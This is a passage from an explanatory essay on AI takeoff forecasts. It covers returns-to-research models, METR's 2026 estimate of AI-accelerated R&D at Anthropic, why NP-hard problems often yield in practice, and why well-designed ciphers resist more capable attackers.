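These objections are enough to defeat the eight-step argument, which needs every one of its premises. But they support only the claim that AI could become very powerful, and a takeoff also requires AI to improve very fast. Gwern's replies could all be correct even if AI took a century of slowing progress to get far above human level. A narrower version of Naam's worry about speed remains, which is that AI research might get harder faster than AI gets better at doing it. Gwern concluded that complexity classes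 offer little guidance, and that anyone who wants to set limits on AI has to study how resources turn into capability.

### Returns to research on fixed hardware

Better chips take years to design and manufacture, so forecasters who expect an especially fast takeoff usually expect it to come from software. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked what would happen if AI could do all the research needed to improve AI software while the amount of hardware stayed the same.

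In their toy example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is efficient enough to run two AI researchers on the same hardware. Suppose the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, and the one after that eighteen. The doublings then take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out. If the next doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, they happen in 1.5 months and then in about five weeks. Research gets harder in both cases, but each doubling also gives the AI twice as many researchers, so progress speeds up if the number of papers needed per doubling grows by less than a factor of two and slows down if it grows by more.

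Economists have a more general version, which they developed to study how research drives economic growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sets it out for AI. Let A be the software level, the amount of research work that a given computer can do when it runs the software, and let R be the total research effort. Then

growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β).

The growth rate is proportional, such as 5% a month, and k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is usually no more than 1, because doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress when they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

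Once AI does all the research on fixed hardware, R rises in proportion to A, since software that is twice as efficient does twice the research on the same chips. We can therefore replace R with A and absorb the hardware into a new constant, c:

growth rate of A = c × A^λ × A^(−β) = c × A^(λ−β).

If λ/β is greater than 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and progress accelerates. If it is below 1, progress slows, and if it is exactly 1, the software keeps improving at a steady percentage rate.

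Every time A doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 and each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before. With the same λ and β = 0.8, the ratio is 0.75 and each doubling takes 15% longer. Suppose the first doubling takes six months in both cases:

| Doubling | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.8 |
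|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 2nd | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| 3rd | 4.5 | 7.9 |
| 4th | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| 5th | 3.4 | 10.4 |
| 6th | 3.0 | 12.0 |

Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, take just under three years in the accelerating case and about ten years in the other.

Naam's N² law also fits this model. If each generation builds on earlier work instead of starting from scratch, doubling the software level requires four times as much total work, which corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 2, a ratio of 0.5. The ceiling in the earlier table disappears, but each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so Naam would still be right that there is no runaway.

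Progress can remain fast for a while even as it slows. Eth and Davidson considered a case where the ratio is 0.7, the first doubling takes one month, and each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. Software would still improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Whether people noticed a takeoff would depend on both the ratio and how fast AI was improving when the slowdown began.

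Taken literally, the accelerating column implies that the software would become infinitely good before the end of the fourth year, which nobody expects, because its infinitely many doubling times add up to only about 46 months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that AI improves in rounds, since researchers must design and train a system before it can help with the next one. To become infinitely good by a fixed date, the AI would have to complete infinitely many rounds by then, so the time per round would have to shrink towards zero. If every round takes at least, say, a week, growth can outpace any exponential for some time but cannot become infinite. In the paper's more plausible scenario, progress speeds up while AI takes over the research, continues at a fast but steady percentage rate, and finally levels off. The paper also points out that if AI merely made research ten times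 faster, with no further acceleration, every year would bring a decade's progress.

### Estimates of the ratio

The ratio λ/β is roughly the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Eth and Davidson could therefore estimate it from human research, by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the research effort grew. For algorithms in general, for example, they found a typical improvement of 28% a year on large problems. The number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year, which suggests a ratio of around 4. They warned readers to take this number with an especially large grain of salt. Most of their other estimates came from the research group Epoch AI:

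| Field | Estimated ratio |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (plausible range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Eth and Davidson gave image recognition more weight than the other fields Epoch studied, and preliminary work by Epoch suggested that language models had a ratio at least as high. They thought these figures didn't account for separate improvements multiplying one another, or for new software doing things that old software couldn't do at all, and that each of these might raise the ratio by up to a factor of two. Their best guess for the ratio was between 1 and 4. The upward adjustments are judgements, however, and without them the image-recognition range includes values both below and above 1.

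The data also come from decades in which researchers had more hardware every year. This is a serious problem because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which need computers, so some of the progress that the estimates credit to people may have come from chips. More hardware also lets researchers look for algorithms that work only at a new scale, where nobody has yet found the easy ideas. A software-only takeoff would have neither source of progress.

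Eth and Davidson replied that more efficient software lets the same hardware run more experiments, and that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. They added that abundant AI labour could catch bugs before an experiment starts and stop the experiment as soon as the answer is clear. Even so, they lowered their best guess to between 0.5 and 2. Training a leading model also takes months, which they thought would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it, since developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs.

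A range of 0.5 to 2 means that each doubling could take twice as long as the last, or that doublings could keep getting quicker. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the data are weak and the models misspecified, and that experiments would be the best way to make progress. Forethought's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, provides little independent confirmation, because both Forethought papers rely heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues.

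### Evidence from 2026

In 2026, outsiders got a much better look at how AI affects AI research when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from the inside. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

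METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

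Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and when METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would explain the gap. Readers can't check much of the case for the higher figure. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster, and much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

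The result still surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, AI that improves AI.) METR also found no strong diminishing returns or bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration. This finding bears most directly on Naam's argument, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

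Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for progress that is twice as fast because of AI. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that models from as early as July had crossed the company's early warning threshold. In the first week of November, Anthropic stated in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for accelerated progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged from METR's report that the company had already crossed it. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic study.)

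Cotra estimated how much more work researchers must be getting done if progress has doubled. Better models come from more training compute as well as better software, so software progress probably has to be two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Software progress in turn depends on both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, speeding up software progress by some factor takes the square of that factor in labour, or four to nine times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raised the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff, when asked informally, said their own work had sped up by a factor of about twelve.

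If Cotra is roughly right, doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic took about ten times as much research labour, so progress sped up despite steeply diminishing returns to labour. Cotra's square rule amounts to setting λ at 0.5 when hardware is fixed, so a software-only takeoff would need β below 0.5. The title of Cotra's post describes an acceleration that has already happened, but the subtitle's "naive extrapolation" to superintelligence within a year depends on that acceleration compounding.

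METR's result does not show whether rising difficulty would stop a takeoff. The follow-up paper from Forethought treats the first speed-up from AI researchers and the returns to research as separate quantities, because progress can jump when AI starts to help and then slow down again. Ten times as much labour would speed up research for a while even with a ratio of 0.7. Anthropic was also not working with fixed hardware. A pace that kept rising after AI had taken over most of the research, with hardware roughly constant, would be better evidence for a ratio above 1.

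Anthropic does not seem to have reached that stage. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from the company's internal data that AI would lead its research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year. Partial automation matters because the model above assumes that AI does everything. If people must do the work that takes up a quarter of a project's time, even infinitely fast AI on the rest can make the project only four times as fast. Companies can reduce this problem by moving people to the tasks that AI does badly, but they can't remove it until AI can do those tasks too.

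Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### Institutions and open-ended tasks

A takeoff inside AI companies could still change the outside world slowly, because people and organizations take time to adapt. For instance, a hospital that buys a better diagnostic system may have to retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes, and a smarter model wouldn't necessarily speed up either.

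Such delays are compatible with a ratio well above 1, because λ and β describe research and not hospitals. The forecasts would face a bigger problem if AI kept improving on tasks whose results are easy to verify but not on open-ended ones. METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that much recent progress came from training on problems with checkable answers, and that performance could level off where no such check exists. AI could then improve explosively at software engineering and mathematics while hardly improving at judging whether a government policy is wise.

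The difference between well-specified and poorly specified tasks also matters for the feedback loop, since AI research includes both. Running an experiment and checking its result is often well specified, but deciding which questions deserve a year of work is much less so. If AI stays poor at choosing questions, the pace of research will still depend partly on humans.

### Why NP-complete problems are a separate matter

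None of these possible bottlenecks is an NP-complete problem, and a proof that P ≠ NP would not change λ or β. Gwern's list of tasks in difficult complexity classes includes training deep neural networks, which AI companies do routinely because they only need a network that is better than the last one, not the best possible one.

In Eth and Davidson's estimates, Boolean satisfiability has the highest ratio of the fields that Epoch studied. This problem asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true, and it is NP-complete. Linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of simple constraints, is in P, but its ratio is only 1.1. If complexity classes determined how much progress research produces, we would expect the opposite order. A takeoff needs research to keep improving AI fast enough, and research could do that for a long time without anyone finding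 an efficient method for every case of an NP-complete problem.

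## Why many formally hard tasks yield in practice

In 1972 Richard Karp showed that NP-complete problems occur throughout science and business. He later concluded in *P Versus NP* that most problems of arranging, routing or scheduling things are NP-complete, and hence very probably hard to solve. A cartoon in Garey and Johnson's 1979 textbook shows an employee telling his boss that he can't find a fast algorithm, but neither can all these famous people. Lance Fortnow wrote in *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) that the cartoon implied you should give up once you knew a problem was NP-complete. He now treats NP-completeness as a reason to try other approaches, because modern tools often solve the practical cases or come close.

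Karp and Fortnow can both be right, because NP-completeness is about solving every possible input exactly. Jack Edmonds helped make polynomial time the standard of efficiency, but he also warned in 1965 that it would be unfortunate if "any rigid criterion" held back algorithms that don't meet it (quoted in Recht 2026, *Galactus the Devourer*). One of his examples was the simplex method for linear programming, which takes exponential time on inputs designed to slow it down but is usually fast on the problems that companies need to solve.

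### Satisfiability solvers

Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, was the first problem proved NP-complete. A typical SAT formula is a long list of clauses, each requiring at least one of a few variables to have a specified value, true or false. A million variables have two to the power of one million possible combinations of values, yet engineers routinely use SAT solvers to check chips and software. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023) traces the breakthrough to conflict-driven clause learning, which two programs, GRASP and Chaff, established around the turn of the millennium.

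Suppose a solver is drawing up a guest list. If Ann and Ben both come, one clause requires Cat to come too, and another requires her to stay away. The solver invites Ann, makes fifty unrelated choices about other guests, and then invites Ben. It now can't satisfy both clauses, whether or not it invites Cat.

An older solver would undo its latest choice and leave Ben out. If it later had to revise the fifty other choices, it might invite Ben again and hit the same contradiction, in the worst case once for each of 2⁵⁰ combinations. A clause-learning solver traces the contradiction back to its cause, which is inviting both Ann and Ben. It then adds the clause "not both Ann and Ben" and jumps back past the fifty irrelevant choices. Solvers also restart often while keeping most of what they have learned, so an unlucky early choice wastes less time.

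This approach was up to a hundred times as fast as any other on early formulas from hardware checking, which had tens of thousands of variables. Gwern cites a 2012 program that solved a satellite-planning problem with 19.9 million variables and 70 million clauses without ever having to undo a choice. It took 14.5 seconds, not counting the time to translate the problem into a formula.

The usual explanation is that formulas from industry have a "hidden structure" that solvers exploit even though no one specifies it. For example, the variables may fall into clusters with few links between them, so a solver can assign values to most of the variables in one cluster without affecting the other clusters.

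Better worst-case algorithms contribute little to this success. In October 2026 OpenAI published a SAT algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than most theorists had thought possible. But Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input that fits in any computer's memory.

### Near-optimal tours

The travelling-salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. In 2006 researchers found the shortest tour of 85,900 points, a computation that would have taken a single processor 136 years. Others have found the shortest tour of nearly 50,000 British pubs.

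Researchers can handle many more places if they accept a tour slightly longer than the shortest one. By 2007 they had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. On a 10,000-kilometre journey, that difference would add less than five kilometres.

Researchers can show that a tour is close to the shortest possible without knowing the shortest tour. They first solve an easier problem with relaxed rules, for example one that allows several separate loops instead of one round trip. The best solution to the easier problem can't be longer than the shortest real tour, so it provides a lower bound. Researchers then shorten their tour and raise the bound until the two nearly meet. Closing the last fraction of a per cent can take an enormous amount of computing, but the difference would hardly matter to a delivery company.

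This doesn't work for every problem. Finding even roughly the largest group of people in a network who are all friends with one another is NP-hard in the worst case. The new SAT algorithm doesn't help find the exact shortest travelling-salesman tour either, because, as Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), translating the problem into SAT adds too many variables.

### Protein structures and Go

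A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists want to predict the shape from the chain. Ramez Naam listed some cases of protein folding as exponentially difficult problems when he argued against a runaway takeoff. Finding the shape with the lowest energy is NP-hard even in very simplified models.

DeepMind's AlphaFold mostly avoids that search. Its developers trained a neural network on the many thousands of protein structures that laboratories had already worked out, and on the sequences of related proteins. If two distant parts of a chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, and the network learned to use clues like this. In 2020 Fortnow judged it nearly as accurate as experiments. AlphaFold can't find the best shape for every chain a theorist might invent, but biologists rarely need it to. Living things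 depend on proteins that fold reliably within a reasonable time, so evolution has already removed many of the difficult cases.

Go programs also win without solving the general problem, which may be harder than any problem in NP. When AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it used one neural network to suggest moves and another to estimate who was ahead. It explored only a tiny fraction of the possible continuations. According to Gwern, small improvements in predicting the next move made a large difference to AlphaGo's ranking. By 2018, human experts could no longer improve the programs' play by teaming up with them.

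Sometimes it is easier to change the problem than to solve it as given. In Gwern's example, a warehouse robot is worse than a person at finding its way around, but the owner can paint white lines on the floor for it to follow.

### Finding proofs

Mathematics looks like a much harder test, because one serious gap invalidates a proof, and a lucky guess counts only if somebody can check it.

The question "Does this statement have a formal proof of at most *n* symbols?" is in NP because a computer can check a proposed proof in polynomial time. Without the limit on length, the question would be undecidable. Kurt Gödel asked about the length-limited version in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, long before anyone had defined NP. He realized that a fast method for solving it would let machines take over much of mathematicians' work. Trying every possible proof is hopeless, since an alphabet of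 100 symbols allows 10^2,000,000 texts of a million symbols.

Finding a proof of bounded length is an NP-complete problem, so a fast algorithm for NP would find any proof that wasn't too long. When the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven problems in 2000, theorists joked that a proof of P = NP would be worth seven million, because you could use it to solve the other six. Fortnow recalled the joke in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). By then, AI had produced a computer-checked proof for one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed within weeks, and Aaronson reported AI proofs of an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP.

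AI is now doing what the joke said you would need P = NP for, but it doesn't follow that P = NP. In *The P Versus NP Problem*, the Clay Institute's official description, Cook (2022) asks whether *every* problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm. For proof search, such an algorithm would have to find a proof whenever a short enough one existed, and correctly report when there was none, in polynomial time. Nobody has shown that any AI system can guarantee this.

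AI often fails to find proofs. In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (June 2026), Fortnow estimated that for every AI proof, there were hundreds of problems on which people had tried AI without making progress. The models have improved since then, but we still can't conclude from a failure that no short proof exists, because the model might have missed one.

The theorems that mathematicians care about are also far from typical statements. People have been building theory around the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, and a good mathematician or a good model can break such a problem into lemmas, reuse old ideas and recognize when an approach is promising. Finding an encryption key is a different kind of problem. If the statement "some 128-bit key turns this message into that scrambled text" is true, it has a short proof, which is the key and the encryption worked out step by step. A machine that could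 quickly find every short proof could therefore quickly find AES keys. But a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, however impressive, would give no reason to think that the same machine could find the key.

We might see these successes whether or not P equals NP. Ken Regan, writing on the blog GLL (2020), believes P and NP are different but remarks that mathematical nature does "a bang-up job" of making them look the same. Aaronson has met practical people who find it obvious that P = NP "in real life", and just as many who find the opposite obvious.

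### Optiland

Fortnow named this strange situation in December 2020 on the blog Computational Complexity. He began with the benefits of a fast algorithm for NP. Learning would become easy, because a computer could look for the smallest program that fits the data. Computers would then see, understand speech and translate almost perfectly, and they would forecast weather and earthquakes much better.

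Fortnow pointed out that a smartphone could already unlock itself by recognizing a face, answer spoken questions and translate. He added the pub tour, AlphaFold, and programs that beat people at chess, Go and poker, a feat that even P = NP wouldn't guarantee. Meanwhile, the same techniques had done little to break ciphers. He called this world Optiland. People seemed to be getting the benefits of a fast algorithm for NP while keeping the ciphers that such an algorithm would break.

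Fortnow developed the idea in an article for the January 2022 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, which he announced in a blog post of the same title, *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible* (2021). He was asked to update a survey from 2009, but the P versus NP problem had hardly changed, so he wrote about how much computing had changed instead. Richard Lipton's *Make A Trillion Dollars* (2021) highlighted the article's idea of "computational friction". Physical friction is a nuisance, but we need it to control our movements, and the difficulty of NP-hard problems may be similarly useful.

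The 2022 article also listed what Optiland still lacked. Machine learning was bad at adding up long lists of numbers. Fortnow dreamed of giving an AI system one of his papers and having it fill in the details of the informal proofs and verify them, but he thought this was a long way off.

In 2024 he corrected the theory in another post on Computational Complexity. It had seemed to him that we were living in both Heuristica and Cryptomania, which Impagliazzo's definitions rule out. He suggested adding a new world, perhaps called "Practica", and listed some branches of theory that might help define it. But he admitted that he didn't have the answers or even know the right questions.

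In November 2026 Fortnow wrote that he had failed to imagine AI finding proofs itself within five years, rather than just filling in the details of his. In June he had described a "huge chasm" between the problems AI was solving and the Millennium problems, and AI crossed it within months. He said he had given up predicting what AI would prove next, except that he still doesn't expect it to settle P versus NP.

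Fortnow explained why in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). A proof that P ≠ NP has to rule out every efficient algorithm, including ones that work in ways nobody would think of. He compared setting AI on the problem to getting many cavemen to work together on reaching the moon. A reader replied that people could once have said the same of the Kepler conjecture about stacking spheres, whose proof had to rule out every possible arrangement. Fortnow's reason is serious, but his record on other forecasts makes it hard to share his confidence.

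These mistakes don't weaken the case for Optiland, because AI has delivered more of the benefits of P = NP than Fortnow expected, and sooner. If the idea turns out to be wrong, it will more likely be because someone breaks the ciphers.

### Easy inputs or good solvers?

A bigger problem with Optiland is that "in practice" can be circular. If the practical cases are just the ones people manage to solve, the claim that we can solve them is trivial. To avoid this, we need to know whether the successes come from properties of the inputs or of the solvers.

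Better solvers are clearly part of the reason. In an experiment called the Time Leap Challenge, Fichte and colleagues ran twenty-year-old SAT solvers on new computers and modern solvers on twenty-year-old computers. The formulas had not become easier over that time, and they conclude that better algorithms drive progress more than better hardware does.

But the inputs matter enormously, and their size is a poor guide to their difficulty. Readers of Fortnow's blog supplied the factoring and AES examples in this table when he announced the 2022 article:

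| Formula | Variables | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite planning | 19.9 million | Solved in 14.5 seconds |
| Factoring a product of large primes | Under 100,000 | Out of reach |
| Finding a 128-bit AES key | Under 10,000 | As hard as breaking AES |
| Fitting 21 pigeons into 20 holes, one to a hole | 420 | Exponentially hard for plain clause learning as the numbers grow |

A child can see that the pigeons won't fit, but a clause-learning solver has no rule for counting. It derives new clauses by combining old ones, as it did with Ann and Ben, and Armin Haken proved in 1985 that any proof of this kind that the pigeons won't fit must grow exponentially with the number of holes. The difficulty can disappear if programmers add a rule for recognizing constraints that involve counting. Nobody has found a rule that would help in the same way with AES.

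SAT researchers told Fortnow that the hard problems are the ones somebody designed to be hard. Ciphers fit that description well, but there are exceptions. One is the puzzle of colouring the cells of a grid with a few colours so that no rectangle has four corners of the same colour. Nobody invented it to defeat computers, yet a reader wrote in 2021 that its SAT formulas were very small and completely out of reach.

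Users also make problems easier for their solvers without noticing. Another reader pointed out that it is easy to write small formulas that no solver can handle, but solver developers don't bother with them because they don't occur in industry. They don't occur there partly because engineers learn to avoid those patterns when they turn a problem into a formula. So problems are easy in practice partly because solver developers and users have adapted to each other, whereas a codemaker has no reason to avoid formulas that are hard to solve.

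Researchers have tried to measure the hidden structure directly. Some measures correlate well with how fast solvers run but guarantee nothing about a particular formula. Other work provides guarantees, but mostly for special algorithms that explicitly look for the structure, not for the solvers people use. Fichte and colleagues still list why SAT solving works so well, and where it struggles, as open questions.

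### Practical problems that still resist

Fortnow wrote in *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026) that you now rarely meet a problem you can't solve unless you go looking for one. It reminded him of taking his daughter to a snowy car park to practise handling a skid, where she braked hard and the anti-lock brakes stopped the car. In November he asked what P = NP would let anyone do, apart from breaking codes, that they couldn't already do by other means.

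Jeremy Kun, who had worked on planning data centres at Google, gave some answers in *NP-hard does not mean easy* (2023), an issue of the newsletter Halfspace. His team wanted to put all the decisions into one model, with figures ranging from the cost of a single memory stick to the power use of every Google data centre, and have a program find the cheapest plan. The best solvers in the world couldn't solve it in a reasonable time, such as twelve hours. The figures also differed so much in size that they caused rounding errors, which sent the search in the wrong direction.

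Accepting a nearly optimal plan didn't solve this, because all the small decisions together might affect only the last 0.01% of the cost. The solver could get them badly wrong while staying within its margin, and the people responsible for them would rightly complain. Kun's team had to split the model into parts and give up on finding the best overall plan.

Ready-made SAT solvers were also too slow for some package managers, the programs that choose compatible versions of software. Package managers need clause learning, so the developers of these ones rewrote the method with rules of thumb for their own field. Researchers planning ranger patrols against poachers found that standard solvers couldn't handle parks of the size they needed, and others had reached the same limit when scheduling airport patrols. Both groups broke the problem into parts, but showing that the combined answer was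 still optimal took a lot of extra work.

Kun was writing in 2023, and better solvers may have solved some of these cases since. But his team deliberately packed as much as it could into each model, and people who get a better solver are likely to do the same. Solver failures are probably more common than the literature suggests, because researchers seldom publish them.

Fortnow's example, from December 2026, is a request from the head of Meta to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. With three billion users there are more than 10²²²⁸ groups of 300, and for networks in general nobody knows a method much better than trying them all. A real network may be easier to search. Every member of the group needs at least 299 friends, so an engineer could delete everyone who has fewer, and repeat this until everyone left has at least 299 friends among those remaining. Whether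 the remaining network is small enough to search depends on how Facebook's friendships are arranged, which can't be inferred from the problem's NP-completeness.

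## Why ciphers resist a more capable attacker

Someone attempting the Facebook request may get lucky, because nobody arranged those friendships to make the search hard. A cipher's designers choose the problem, and they try to remove everything that helps solvers with other problems, such as regular patterns in the input, signs that a search is getting closer, and approximate answers that are good enough.

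### Problems made to order

A cipher's users give the attacker a new problem every time they pick a key. They need to pick it at random, because people's own choices are predictable. German operators in the Second World War sometimes used initials or runs of neighbouring keyboard letters for Enigma settings that were meant to be random, and the codebreakers at Bletchley Park exploited this. An attacker can learn an operator's habits but can't predict the results of 128 fair coin flips. If a program instead derives a 128-bit key from one of a million common passwords, the attacker has only a million possibilities to try, about as many as for a 20-bit key.

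A random problem isn't always hard, though. Aaronson's example is random satisfiability formulas in which each clause mentions three variables. With few clauses per variable, a solution is easy to find, and with many, it is easy to see that none exists. The difficult formulas have about 4.27 clauses per variable, and even very close to that ratio, a method called survey propagation can solve them quickly. The same method fails badly when each clause mentions four variables.

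The person who sets the problem also has to know the answer, since the legitimate receiver needs it. *The Complexity of Public-Key Cryptography* (Barak, 2017) describes one way to do this. It starts with a random network of a million people in which any two are friends with probability one half. The largest group of mutual friends probably has no more than about 40 members. The setter then picks 100 people at random and makes them all friends with one another. The setter knows this group, but anyone else would have to find it, and the known polynomial-time methods only work when the planted group has at least roughly 1,000 members, the square root of the population.

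### A nearly correct key

A bicycle lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 combinations. If each dial clicks at the correct digit, a thief can solve one dial at a time and needs at most 40 tries. If an attacker could find a 128-bit key one bit at a time in the same way, 128 tries would be enough.

Modern ciphers give an attacker no sign that a guessed key is partly right. In AES, changing one bit of the key changes about half the bits of the encrypted message, in no visible pattern. With a 128-bit key, a guess that has 127 bits right therefore produces the same sort of gibberish as one that has 64 right, the average for a random guess.

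Machine learning usually works by making many small improvements. A Go program that gets slightly better at choosing moves wins slightly more often, so its developers can tell that a change helped. A search for an AES key gives no such feedback, because every wrong key looks equally wrong to the attacker. An almost correct key is also useless, since it doesn't produce an almost correct message, whereas the delivery company could accept five extra kilometres.

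Theorists make this idea precise with pseudorandom functions, whose outputs no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random ones without the key. These functions exist if one-way functions do, and no learner, however capable, could efficiently predict one from examples. Conversely, Barak explains that if some data contain enough information to determine the process that generated them, but no efficient algorithm can work it out, that process yields a one-way function. Fortnow's Optiland is possible because faces, speech and proteins don't look like the output of a pseudorandom function.

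Designers get this behaviour by repeating simple steps many times. AES applies the same scrambling step, called a round, at least ten times. BLAKE3, a hash function (a method of computing a short fingerprint of a file), mixes addition with XOR. XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and writes 1 wherever they differ. In binary, 0111 plus 0001 is 1000, because the carry runs through three places, while 0111 XOR 0001 is 0110. Aumasson explains in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026) that each operation destroys patterns that would be simple under the other, so an attacker has no simpler description of the computation than the full list of steps.

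Building a function that nobody can reverse is surprisingly easy if the function doesn't have to be fast. Barak thinks the skill lies mostly in making ciphers efficient, and that designers would have a much easier job if they could accept a cipher 100 times slower, with 1,000 rounds instead of ten.

### What more computing power buys

If a cipher has no shortcut, the attacker has to guess keys, and guessing takes speed but no intelligence. Suppose a machine tests 10¹⁸ keys a second. To try every 128-bit key, it needs

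2¹²⁸ ÷ 10¹⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁰ seconds ≈ 1.1 × 10¹³ years,

or almost 800 times the age of the universe. On average it finds the right key halfway through. The world's entire Bitcoin-mining capacity in 2026 would need about 9 billion years, according to *Contrary to popular superstition, AES 128 is just fine*, which implies roughly 10²¹ guesses a second.

A million is about 2²⁰, so a million times more computing power is worth only 20 bits of key:

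| Key length | Time to try all keys at 10¹⁸ a second | With a million times more power | Doublings of power until the search takes one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 18 seconds | 18 millionths of a second | None |
| 80 bits | 14 days | 1.2 seconds | None |
| 128 bits | 1.1 × 10¹³ years | 11 million years | 43 |
| 192 bits | 2 × 10³² years | 2 × 10²⁶ years | 107 |
| 256 bits | 3.7 × 10⁵¹ years | 3.7 × 10⁴⁵ years | 171 |

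These enormous times are less comforting if computing power keeps doubling, because enough doublings would make any fixed key length searchable. With one doubling every two years, searching all 128-bit keys within a year would become possible in about 87 years. If an extreme takeoff brought one doubling a month, it would become possible in less than four years.

A 256-bit key adds 128 more doublings, which lengthens the 87 years to about 340 and the four years to about 14. AES runs 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 with a 256-bit key, so the longer key requires only about 40% more work from the user, while the attacker has 2¹²⁸ times as many keys to search.

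Changing a cipher takes more than computation, however. A LessWrong post, *notes on the anthropic cryptographic blogpost*, argues that sufficiently capable AI will help attackers of ciphers more than defenders, because companies are slow to switch and must physically replace some equipment. A longer key also doesn't protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded.

### Energy limits

The doublings can't continue forever, because computers need energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

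At Landauer's limit, trying 2¹²⁸ keys would take about 10¹⁸ joules if each guess erased only one bit, which is roughly what the world uses in 14 hours. But testing a key takes thousands of operations, and if each test erased 10,000 bits, the search would take 10²² joules, or about 16 years of the world's energy use. Real chips also use far more energy than Landauer's limit. The search would therefore take an impractical amount of energy today, but the limit doesn't by itself rule out 2¹²⁸ steps.

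For 2²⁵⁶ steps it is a much more serious obstacle. Even at one erased bit per guess, the search would take

2²⁵⁶ × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 3.3 × 10⁵⁶ joules.

The Sun will give off about 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ joules over its lifetime, so the attacker would need the lifetime output of nearly three trillion Suns. Landauer's minimum falls with temperature, but cooling the computer to 3 degrees above absolute zero would reduce the energy needed only about a hundredfold.

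The limit applies only to erasing information, so a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards, has in principle no minimum energy per step. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done this way. Nobody has built a large reversible computer, and one would still need to make about 3.7 × 10⁵⁹ guesses a second to try all 2²⁵⁶ keys in ten billion years. If every atom in the Earth were a computer, each would have to make almost three billion guesses a second.

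### Quantum search

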